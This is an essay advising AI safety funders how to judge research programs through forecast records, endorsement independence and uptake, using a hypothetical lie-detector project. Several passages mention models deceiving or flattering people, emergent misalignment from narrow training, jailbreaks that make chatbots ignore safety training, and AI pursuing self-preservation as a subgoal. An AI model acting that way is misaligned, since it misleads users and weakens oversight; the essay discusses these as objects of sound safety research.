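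### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Few people in AI safety have long public records of predictions, but many have followed a bet between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

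In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI said it had followed the rules for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter under Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

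Christiano had written in advance that a win would give Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which means doubling the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide. The factor of two is the likelihood ratio, 16% divided by 8%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. One commenter thought doubling was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that observers could reasonably update much less than his formula implied.

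Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky won the bet because he gave it a higher probability than Christiano did. On this question alone, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. A 50% forecast would have scored better, at 0.25.

The bet also had little to do with their larger disagreement about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano described it as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Other questions would have been more relevant, but the two could not find one they answered differently. Christiano later wrote on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own domain are, and that Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that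 the medals provided little information even about AI's progress in mathematics, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved by then.

Funders could still copy Christiano's practice of writing down, before he knew the result, how losing would change his mind. He expected that a loss would raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to about 50%. A program that does this before an experiment will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

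### A dispute over a longer record

The bet covered one question, but *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) covers more than two decades of Yudkowsky's views. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making the decisive breakthrough with little computing power, but progress since then has relied on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel concluded that people estimating the risk from AI should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about it for a long time.

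Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many people have cleaner records because they never made a big claim. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had been unusually good at noticing which ideas mattered. He thought newcomers should defer to Yudkowsky about which arguments to take seriously, but correct for his overconfidence about probabilities.

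Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, answered that this makes sense for someone looking for new ideas, but people who have to make decisions need the probabilities too. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then work to stop a pandemic from doing so is worth about a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without AI. If the figure is below 50%, the pandemic work keeps more than half its value. Ngo replied that grantmakers should adjust an expert's whole view of the problem for overconfidence and then give it some weight, rather than adopt the expert's numbers one question at a time. He calculated that for one of Shah's examples this would change a grant's estimated value only about twofold.

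From the start, Garfinkel had called his examples cherry-picked. Reflecting on the post later, he conceded that he should have explained how he chose them and that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about how much to defer. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that being early to an idea does not make someone reliable about it later.

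Ngo's objection is a good reason to compare people only on questions they have all answered, because otherwise people who make no predictions look accurate. Shah is right that a funder can't avoid using probabilities. But a fair list of predictions has to be made before the outcomes occur. Garfinkel chose his examples after he knew, or thought he knew, how they had turned out, so nobody could use his list to settle how good Yudkowsky's record is.

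Someone who has correctly forecast AI progress for ten years is worth listening to about which systems developers will build, which bears on the second link in a program's chain. But that record does not show that they can tell whether a method for detecting lies will work. A record of predicting experimental results would be closer to what a funder needs, and researchers have begun to measure how well people and AI models make such predictions.

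### Can anyone predict which research will work?

Experts in one study did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas had worked better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked 25 natural language processing researchers which had performed better on most of the tests in the paper. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes per judgment, and their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs. The best expert on each topic averaged 60.0%, but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their answers to the same questions.

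They also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, only seven more pairs than the experts, but it also got 77% of a larger set of 1,585 right. Without the training, its accuracy was close to chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, most of which were used for training. A small model trained on past outcomes was right 77.1% of the time, while GPT-5, a far larger model without this training, was right 61.1%.

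Newer models do better without special training, at least on ordinary machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed changes to programs that solved eight data-science tasks, then carried them out. Half the proposed changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five leading models predicted the effects of 269 of the changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and the worst did so 69% of the time. Even Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for only about half the variation in the size of the effects, and all five models underestimated the large ones. The forecasts are therefore least reliable for identifying the rare idea with a large effect, which some funders hope to find.

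In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same project. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. In another part of the study, a model that had to keep thinking between experiments often wrote down numerical predictions and its conditions for stopping. It seemed to use its computing time better than it normally did, but the difference could have been chance, and it also searched the literature more widely. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that their tasks give quick, clear feedback and that they did not measure skill at choosing which problems to work on. A funder choosing between AI safety programs mostly needs that skill, and feedback in AI safety is much worse.

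Safety results may be harder to predict. Training a language model on data with one narrow flaw can make it behave badly on many unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of its discoverers, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his team had run a small survey before publishing and that respondents did not expect the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* reproduces a later Twitter exchange in which Evans cited this survey to someone who had called the finding fairly straightforward. Without the survey, nobody could have shown that the result was surprising.

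*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test with more than 5,000 questions. Each question asks whether training a particular model on particular data will make a bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception, clearly more common. One measure is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%, and leading AI models, when asked directly, scored between 48% and 65%.

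Chen and colleagues reached 80% by splitting the problem into two steps. An AI model reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often that behaviour has emerged in other training runs and how prone the model was to it before training. The resulting Brier score is 0.134. The behaviour increased in only about 22% of the test cases, so predicting 22% every time would score about 0.17, which is a harder baseline to beat than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. An evaluator should work out this kind of baseline before judging any score.

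These studies give funders little reason to trust their own hunches, or those of an expert who has spent ten minutes on a proposal. But none of the studies tested how well researchers predict the results of their own programs, which they know far more about. If a program's leaders understand their problem better than other people do, they should also be better at predicting their own results, which a funder can check.

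### Ask the program, then ask a rival

Suppose the funder from the earlier example asks the lie detector team to name five results it expects to have within a year and give a probability for each. The leader of the rival proof program gives her own probabilities for the same five without seeing the team's. A year later, the funder records the outcomes in the last column.

| Result within twelve months | Detector team | Rival | Did it happen? |
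|---|---|---|---|
| The detector catches at least 80% of bluffs in a new card game | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| It does as well on another developer's model | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| It catches at least half the lies in a simulated sales negotiation | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes |
| An outside group repeats the team's main result | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| It catches fewer lies in the larger of two models | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
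| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.26 | |

The team did better, but the likelihood ratio is only about 2, so a funder who started at even odds should be about 68% confident that the team's forecasts are more reliable. The individual rows are more useful than the total. The rival was more accurate in the second and fifth rows, which are both about whether the detector works on other models. The funder had given this link in the chain a 50% chance and should now probably lower that estimate.

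The choice of questions matters more than the scoring. The fourth row adds little because both sides expected the same thing. The best questions are those on which the two sides disagree sharply and whose answers bear on a weak link. Finding them may take a few conversations, as it did for Christiano and Yudkowsky. Each question needs a date, a measure, a threshold and a named judge, preferably from outside both programs. The threshold should be larger than the chance variation between repeats of the same experiment. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it.

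The funder should keep the forecasts somewhere that neither side can edit, and pay the rival for her time. The detector team can forecast the proof program's results in return, so that both leaders have something at stake. A general-purpose AI model can cheaply supply a third set of forecasts. If the team can't predict the results of its own experiments better than the model can, its forecasts don't show the special understanding of the problem that they should.

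If a program loses its grant whenever an experiment fails, it will run only experiments that it knows will succeed. A funder who uses forecasts to award grants should reward accuracy. If a team gave an experiment a 70% chance of failing and it fails, the funder should count that as a good forecast. Even then, two programs competing for a single grant have a reason to exaggerate their confidence, because a bold forecast is more likely than a cautious one to score far above the other program's.

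Evaluators can practise on finished studies. A colleague collects fifty papers that the evaluator hasn't read, removes the results, and writes a question about each. At nine minutes a question, this takes about a working day, and it produces more resolved forecasts than most programs will in several years. Someone guessing between two equally likely answers would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high is a fairly good sign that the evaluator is doing better than chance. Nobody in these studies tested whether practice helps human evaluators, though it helped the language models a great deal. Published papers also mostly report methods that worked, so an evaluator who learns to predict that the new method will succeed may do well on the exercise and badly on real proposals.

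### How forecasts mislead

Vague forecasts are the most common problem. No result could prove "We will make significant progress on deception" wrong. Even careful people leave gaps. Christiano's rule for conceding his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky covered partial credit, time limits, computing power, the wording of formal proofs and what it means to build an AI before the contest, but the two had never clearly settled whether an AI that solved the problems later in 2025 would count.

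Forecasts can also be too safe, even if they are precise. A team that predicts with 99% confidence that it will finish its paper by June, and then does, gets a nearly perfect score. But a rival team would have made the same prediction, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the funder learns nothing about which team understands the problem better.

People remember the forecasts that fit their opinion of a program, and after a surprising result many sincerely believe they predicted it. A funder should therefore count only forecasts that someone wrote down beforehand, and should count all of them, including those about projects the program later dropped. Otherwise, a team can protect its record by cancelling any experiment that starts to go badly.

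Even an honest record is usually short. A program that resolves five questions a year needs six years to reach thirty, and the people who made the early forecasts may have left by then. Asking for more small forecasts helps, but small questions tend to be further from what the funder wants to know. For example, a team can correctly predict the result of every experiment while working on a method that will not matter.

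Some programs predict almost nothing that anyone could check soon. Researchers in agent foundations can forecast whether they will prove a certain theorem this year, or what outside reviewers will conclude about their papers, as Nate Soares of MIRI once did. These forecasts show how well the researchers understand their own work and how others see it, but not whether the theorem will apply to a real machine. It would be unfair to count this against them if the question can't be tested yet. But if a program and its critics expect the same things over the next five years, comparing their forecasts won't help a funder decide which is right.

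## Weigh endorsements by how independent they are

If a program has made no predictions that anyone can check soon, a funder will usually ask next what other experts think of it. Experts can endorse a program by writing a letter of support, funding it or joining its staff, or, more weakly, by citing its papers. When several experts endorse the same program, a funder has to work out how much each endorsement adds to the others.

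### What a second endorser adds

Suppose a funder thinks the lie detector team has a 10% chance of building a detector worth using. X, a respected researcher, then endorses the program. The funder thinks X had a 60% chance of endorsing it if the team will succeed and a 20% chance if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The endorsement raises the funder's odds of success from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance.

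Next, a second researcher, Y, endorses the program too. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

P(X and Y endorse, given true) / P(X and Y endorse, given false).

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. The ratio therefore splits into two parts:

When X and Y both endorse a research program's claim, their endorsements together multiply the odds that the claim is true by [P(X endorses, given true) / P(X endorses, given false)] × [P(Y endorses, given X endorses and true) / P(Y endorses, given X endorses and false)]. The second factor is how much Y's endorsement adds once X's is known. If Y would endorse anything X endorses, true or false, that factor is 1 and Y's endorsement adds no evidence.

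The left-hand part is the 3 that the funder has already used, and the right-hand part is what Y adds. Goldman used this result to show that agreement can add no evidence. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand part is 1 / 1 and the follower adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y has a 40% chance of repeating X's view whether that view is true or false. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. As Alexandra (2014) put it, a listener who counts both an expert's claim and a reflector's repetition of it has counted the same evidence twice.

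The table shows how much this matters for the lie detector. Once the funder has accounted for earlier endorsements, each partly independent endorser has an 80% chance of endorsing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false.

| Who endorses the program | Likelihood ratio | Funder's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10% |
| X alone | 3 | 25% |
| X and two reflectors | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 25% |
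| X and two partly independent endorsers | 3 × 1.33 × 1.33 = 5.3 | 37% |
| X and two fully independent endorsers | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 75% |

Two endorsers are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, knowing one's view would not help the funder predict the other's. Good judges who are independent in this sense will still often agree, because both are responding to the same facts. Goldman showed that a second endorser can add evidence with much less independence than this, as long as the second is at least somewhat more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

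Y can meet this condition by not relying on X at all, for example by running a separate experiment. Y can also meet it by starting from X's reasons, looking for objections that X missed, and finding that the reasons still hold. In both cases, Y could have rejected the claim even though X accepted it.

People in AI safety read many of the same papers and essays, but their agreement still has some value. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument about partial dependence. If two experts form a view from the same new book, each still uses their own expertise to judge it, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the view than one who hears from only one of them. A student who copies a classmate's answer to a mathematics problem depends on the classmate completely, so the copied answer gives no further reason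 to believe the original.

Endorsers can also think for themselves and still make the same mistake. For example, two researchers from the same laboratory may each check the detector carefully and overlook the same flaw. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they widen the range of criticism.

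A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman said that even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not want a novice to side with the creationists, partly because he thought they depended more on their opinion leaders. Suppose twenty researchers support a program because one leader does, and the leader was three times as likely to support it if it was good as if it was bad. Two independent critics object, and each was three times as likely to object if the program was bad as if it was good. The combined ratio is 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, so a funder who started at even odds should end up 25% confident that the program is good.

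### Can a funder assume that experts are independent?

A funder often won't know how endorsers are connected. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may then treat experts as independent, because people may presume that a factor they know nothing about is irrelevant until they learn otherwise. By that principle, a novice with no information about links between the experts could simply count how many hold each view.

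Goldman replied that novices do know something about such links. They can reasonably believe that experts in the same field have very often learned from the same third person or group, even when neither expert has influenced the other. This applies especially to AI safety because the field is small. A funder who knows nothing else about a second endorser should give them a ratio closer to 1.33 than to 3.

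David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argued that a completely dependent opinion can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's proof that it cannot relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection with a weather forecast. The people who trust a local meteorologist may know nothing about meteorology but a lot about how often her forecasts have been right. A stranger who is unsure how good she is, and then learns that sensible people rely on her, has more reason to believe her forecast that tomorrow will be cold. The probabilities in the calculation measure what it is reasonable for the stranger to believe, so the followers' trust can raise them.

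Goldman's formula can express Coady's point. Suppose the funder thinks X is equally likely to be an excellent judge, who endorses 90% of good programs and 10% of bad ones, or a mediocre judge, who endorses 60% of good programs and 40% of bad ones. On average, X's endorsement still has a ratio of 3. Y knows nothing about lie detectors but knows X's work well, and has an 80% chance of repeating X's endorsement if X is excellent and a 20% chance if X is mediocre. Once the funder has counted X's endorsement, Y's has a ratio of 1.75 and raises the funder's confidence from 25% to about 37%.

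However, endorsements from followers like Y are evidence only about X. Even if a hundred followers convinced the funder that X was excellent, the funder's confidence would rise only to 50%, whereas three independent endorsers would raise it to 75%. The followers also need some way to tell that X is excellent. The meteorologist's neighbours have seen hundreds of her forecasts come true or fail, but few people in AI safety have a record like that, so their followers may be relying on fame.

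Coady defended going by the numbers, but with qualifications, and he used economists' work on information cascades to show what Goldman gets right. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see earlier choices, so each may sensibly ignore their own evidence. Suppose two funders read a program's papers and support it. A third reads the papers and has slight doubts, but supports it too because two careful funders were convinced. A fourth sees three supporters and does the same. If this continues, a list of ten supporters may reflect the evidence of only two.

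A funder can avoid starting a cascade by collecting each adviser's opinion before they hear anyone else's. Similarly, the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, written for donors, gave its final choice of charities in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

### How one poor adviser leads to others

Funders often find advisers by asking the advisers they already have. Suppose a funder asks a trusted researcher whom else to consult about the lie detector, and the researcher knowingly names three people who already like the program. All three may have formed their views alone and carefully. But the funder would have heard three favourable opinions whether or not the program was good, so together they have a likelihood ratio of 1.

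This is one way to enter what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. He gives three conditions for it: people rely on experts to check their beliefs, use those same beliefs to choose the experts, and have no other way to discover their mistakes. A funder who starts with a mistaken view of how AI systems will develop will probably be impressed by an adviser who shares it. The adviser's arguments make the funder more confident in that view, and the funder then chooses the next adviser in the same way. A newcomer can get into the same position by choosing the wrong first mentor.

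In Nguyen's account, echo chambers can form even when everyone is honest and hard-working. Other writers have described echo chambers that form because broadcasters turn their audiences against every other source, or because people would rather be reassured than informed. Nguyen concludes that where only experts can recognise experts, advisers cannot serve as a safety net.

Nguyen is pessimistic about cures. One proposed cure is to listen to everybody equally, but he reports that in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this helped only if the more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

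Because AI safety has some links to fields that outsiders can check, funders can choose at least one adviser for visible success in machine learning or mathematics, rather than for sounding sensible about AI safety. They can also ask each adviser to name the most capable person who disagrees with them, and consult that person.

Nguyen thinks people can reasonably take some comfort from a lack of criticism only if those around them would notice a mistake and say so. Many AI safety programs are obscure, so a lack of public criticism may not be a further endorsement, but a sign that few people outside the program have read its work.

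### Questions about an endorser

A funder can learn a lot by asking endorsers how they reached their view. An answer is useful if it includes something that could have changed the endorser's mind, such as an attempt to repeat an experiment or an objection that took a week to answer. If the endorser instead cites a friend who admires the team, the funder should talk to the friend. It also helps to ask when the endorser first heard that other people liked the program.

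The funder should also find out whether the endorser ever declines to endorse a program. If someone endorses 90% of good programs and 80% of bad ones, a good program is only about 1.1 times as likely as a bad one to get their endorsement. If they endorse 30% of good programs and 5% of bad ones, that ratio is 6, and one endorsement would raise the funder's confidence that a program is good from 10% to 40%.

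The same problem arises when a program chooses which endorsements to show. Suppose the lie detector team asks ten independent researchers for support, each as good a judge as X, and lists three who agreed. A bad program has about a 32% chance of getting at least three endorsements, while a good one is almost certain to get them. The ratio for a list of three names is therefore about 3, not 27, and the funder should be about 25% confident instead of 75%. If the funder learned that the other seven had all declined, confidence should fall to about 2%. The funder can ask the team whom else it approached, but choosing whom to ask is safer.

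Finally, the funder should ask whether the endorser could have chosen differently. Cotton-Barratt was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group that also worked on AI risk, when he wrote *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016). The *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* pointed out that it would have been inappropriate for him to donate to FHI, so his decision was little evidence of whether MIRI was better than FHI. He would not have given to his employer whichever was better, so the likelihood ratio for that comparison is 1.

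In his post, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he wanted to stop giving to organisations he worked very closely with because he worried about a conflict of interest. He did not mention any rule against donating to his employer. He also said that he preferred funding MIRI to any other technical AI safety work he knew of. That statement is some evidence about FHI's technical work, even though the donation isn't.

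The post also shows why a funder should check what someone has endorsed. Cotton-Barratt donated to MIRI, but he wasn't endorsing its mathematics. He said that his opinion of MIRI's approach had barely changed since the years when he preferred other charities, and that no research agenda had convinced him. He thought other technical safety work needed people more than money, while MIRI had just missed its fundraising target.

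A former MIRI executive commented under the post that they had donated too, and that their reasons were strikingly similar to Cotton-Barratt's, given their different backgrounds. This agreement is some evidence that the reasons were good. But it deserves less weight than agreement between two strangers to MIRI would, because both were responding to the same published review of MIRI, Cotton-Barratt knew several MIRI staff personally, and the commenter had helped run the organization.

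### Money, employers and friends

People with a stake in a program can mislead a funder without lying. Goldman gave the example of an expert who regularly testifies for the defence in one kind of lawsuit. Her future work depends on giving strong testimony now, which may affect what she sincerely believes.

In the cancer drug figures that Goldman cited, 5% of company-sponsored studies and 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions. The difference shows how much a sponsor's interest can reduce the value of a favourable report. Suppose half the drugs in each group were poor. Even if no good drug received an unfavourable conclusion, 90% of the poor drugs in the company-sponsored studies must have avoided one. A good drug would then be at most 1.1 times as likely as a poor one to avoid an unfavourable conclusion in a company-sponsored study, but up to 4.2 times as likely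 in a nonprofit-sponsored one. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may mostly pay to study drugs that already look promising. Similarly, a researcher who endorses only her friends' programs may have chosen her friends for their ability.

Ties like these are common in AI safety. The *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* criticized the disclosures in one large funder's review of MIRI, and said that analysts and the people they assess should not normally live together or date each other's coworkers. Its author had interned at MIRI, had once applied for a job at FHI, and had friends at many of the charities under review. The author disclosed these ties, so readers could allow for them.

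Excluding everyone with a connection to the program would leave a funder with few people who know the work. Asking what each person gains by praising it is more practical. An employee's praise is weak evidence because they would probably give it even if the program were bad. If a rival who competes for the same grants would publicly praise 20% of good programs and 4% of bad ones, a good program is five times as likely as a bad one to get their praise.

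Shared funders are harder to correct for. Suppose most of the researchers who could judge a program hope for money from the foundation that supports it. They have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, so the foundation will have trouble learning about those doubts by asking them. It can promise confidentiality and ask people who don't need its money. Consulting more people with the same interest won't help, because ten of them may exaggerate as much, on average, as two.

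Suppose the lie detector team names five supporters, and the funder speaks to each of them. The ratios below are the funder's estimates, and each one takes into account the rows above it.

| Supporter | What the funder learns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A professor at another university | She repeated the main experiment on her own models | 3 |
| Her former student | He heard her praise the work, then read the paper and its critics | 1.3 |
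| A small foundation | It gave the team a grant because the professor, its only adviser, recommended it | 1 |
| A well-known engineer | He endorses nearly every safety proposal he sees | 1.1 |
| The leader of a rival program | She thinks the experiments are sound but doubts that they will matter | 1.5 |

Together, the five endorsements have a likelihood ratio of about 6.4, which raises the funder's confidence from 10% to about 42%. If the funder had treated all five as independent and as good as the professor's, its confidence would have risen to 96%. The estimates are rough, and the professor's affects the result most. If her ratio were 2 instead of 3, the funder's confidence would fall to about 32%, so a funder with one more hour should use it to find out exactly what she tested.

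### Independent people may know too little

Asking people from outside AI safety would avoid many of these ties, but outsiders may not know enough to help. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. One question was about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it, whereas everyone knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

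Respondents who knew more about safety research held different opinions. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a survey like this can't separate the two explanations. Only about 10% of those invited took part.

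The safety researchers in the survey largely agreed that catastrophic risks are not overstated. A funder should not treat their answers as separate opinions, because most of these researchers came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey. They made up only about 9% of respondents and knew slightly less about machine learning than the other experts.

Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased or unfair systems, might offer both knowledge and independence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. In their sample, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when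 the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The study measured only co-authorship, so researchers in the two fields may still read and influence one another.

An ethics researcher is therefore likely to share fewer colleagues with the lie detector team than another safety researcher would. But Roytburg and Miller also describe a long-running argument that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent from people AI is harming now. A researcher who accepts it may reject a safety program however good its methods are. If she would endorse 10% of good programs and 2% of bad ones, her endorsement has a ratio of 5, but her refusal has a ratio of about 0.92 and should hardly change the funder's mind.

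If every funder consults the same few people, who may seem ideal advisers because they publish in both camps, five favourable decisions may all be based on one person's opinion. Roytburg and Miller found that the most connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so it mostly reflects how much the whole network depends on a few prolific people.

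An independent outsider who knows too little to judge a program is as likely to endorse a bad one as a good one, so their endorsement has a ratio of 1, the same as a reflector's. Funders can learn more from outsiders by asking them narrower questions, such as whether the lie detector team tested its software on lies it hadn't used in training.

People who have studied AI systems for years are best placed to judge whether a detector will still matter for the systems that developers build next, but most of them have ties to the field. The funder can look for specialists who had different teachers, depend on different funders and have publicly disagreed before. If the funder also wants an outsider's view, it should pay that person to read for several days, because most people in Field's survey changed their views little, if at all, after reading a short passage about AI.

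## Read what other researchers do with the work

An endorsement takes little effort. A researcher can praise the lie detector team at a conference in a minute, but rebuilding the detector in her own laboratory takes months that she could have spent on her own ideas. Much of what other researchers do with a program's work is public, so a funder can study it without asking anyone for an opinion.

### What each kind of use costs

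The table ranks five ways other researchers can use the work by how much effort each takes. The percentages are a funder's guesses at the chance that each happens at least once within three years of the team's first paper.

| What someone else does | What it costs them | If the detector works | If it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the paper | A minute | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Publishes a follow-up | Several months | 60% | 35% | 1.7 |
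| Repeats the main result | Weeks or months, for little credit | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Adopts it in a rival program | Months, and some pride | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| Runs it in a deployed system | Engineers, computing power and the risk of public failure | 10% | 1% | 10 |

People avoid putting much effort into work they think is bad, and the more they do with it, the more chances they have to discover its flaws. A researcher who copies a reference from another paper's list is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, who would repeat a claim whether or not it was true. Researchers who write a follow-up paper put in much more effort, but they usually begin by assuming that the original result is right, and they may be able to publish even if it isn't. A replication, however, can fail outright. If a rival adopts the detector, something must have changed her mind, because she had expected it to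 fail and would have gained if it had.

The last row needs care. A developer that runs the detector every day will soon notice false alarms, but may never learn about the lies the detector missed. If the developer adopted it mainly to look responsible, the ratio could be close to 1.

Uptake that takes a lot of effort is also rare, so its absence is weak evidence against the work. On these figures, a detector that no developer uses after three years is only slightly less likely to work than it seemed before (the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or 0.91). A lack of citations is stronger evidence against a paper, with a ratio of 0.5.

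When researchers drop a method, their decision can be informative for the same reason as when they adopt one. Researchers who have spent years on a method have a lot to lose by reporting that it doesn't work, so their negative results deserve more weight than a rival's.

### Do unreliable papers get fewer citations?

Studies of other sciences suggest that the 1.06 for a citation may be too high. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined findings that three large projects had tried to replicate. The findings came from psychology, from economics, and from social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

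Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, and interesting results also attract citations. If so, the link between weaker evidence and more citations should be strongest among papers accepted by the same editors. This doesn't mean that a paper in a leading journal is less reliable than one that every journal rejected.

Other studies found no useful relationship between citations and replicability. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles and found that a failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could have been due to chance. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) estimated the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers, using a model that read their text rather than repeating the experiments, and found that it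 was unrelated to how often other papers cited them.

Citations may be a better guide to quality in machine learning than in other fields, because researchers can often rerun each other's code. But well-known researchers still get cited more, and peer reviewers can rate their work higher too. A funder will learn more from opening ten of the citing papers and counting how many only mention the work, how many use it and how many test it than from the citation count.

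### Three years of sparse autoencoders

A language model computes with neurons, small units that each output a single number. Researchers studying how models work internally had hoped each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

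A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to unpack them. It approximates the model's internal activity x at each moment as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at a given moment. There may be many thousands of features, but the training favours using only a few at a time. If the method works, each feature stands for a concept that a person can name.

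The AI company Anthropic announced progress on this approach in October 2023. Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reproduces part of the announcement, in which the company wrote that people understood the arithmetic of each neuron but not why it led to a model's behaviour. This made it hard to diagnose and fix failures or to certify that a model was safe. Many researchers hoped autoencoders would eventually give a complete list of a model's concepts, including dangerous ones nobody had thought to look for.

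The method spread quickly. By early 2025 it had been the most fashionable topic in its field for a year and a half, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, yet few studies had rigorously compared it with simpler methods. Most studies measured how well an autoencoder rebuilt the model's activity, which is easier than showing that it helps with a practical task. The uptake at this stage showed that other groups could run the method and wanted to improve it, but not that the features were the model's real concepts or that they were useful.

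Bushnaq (2024) had already warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made it predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power used to train the original. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field did not realise this, partly because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. A funder in 2024 would have missed this warning by counting papers, but might have heard it by asking a few specialists what worried them.

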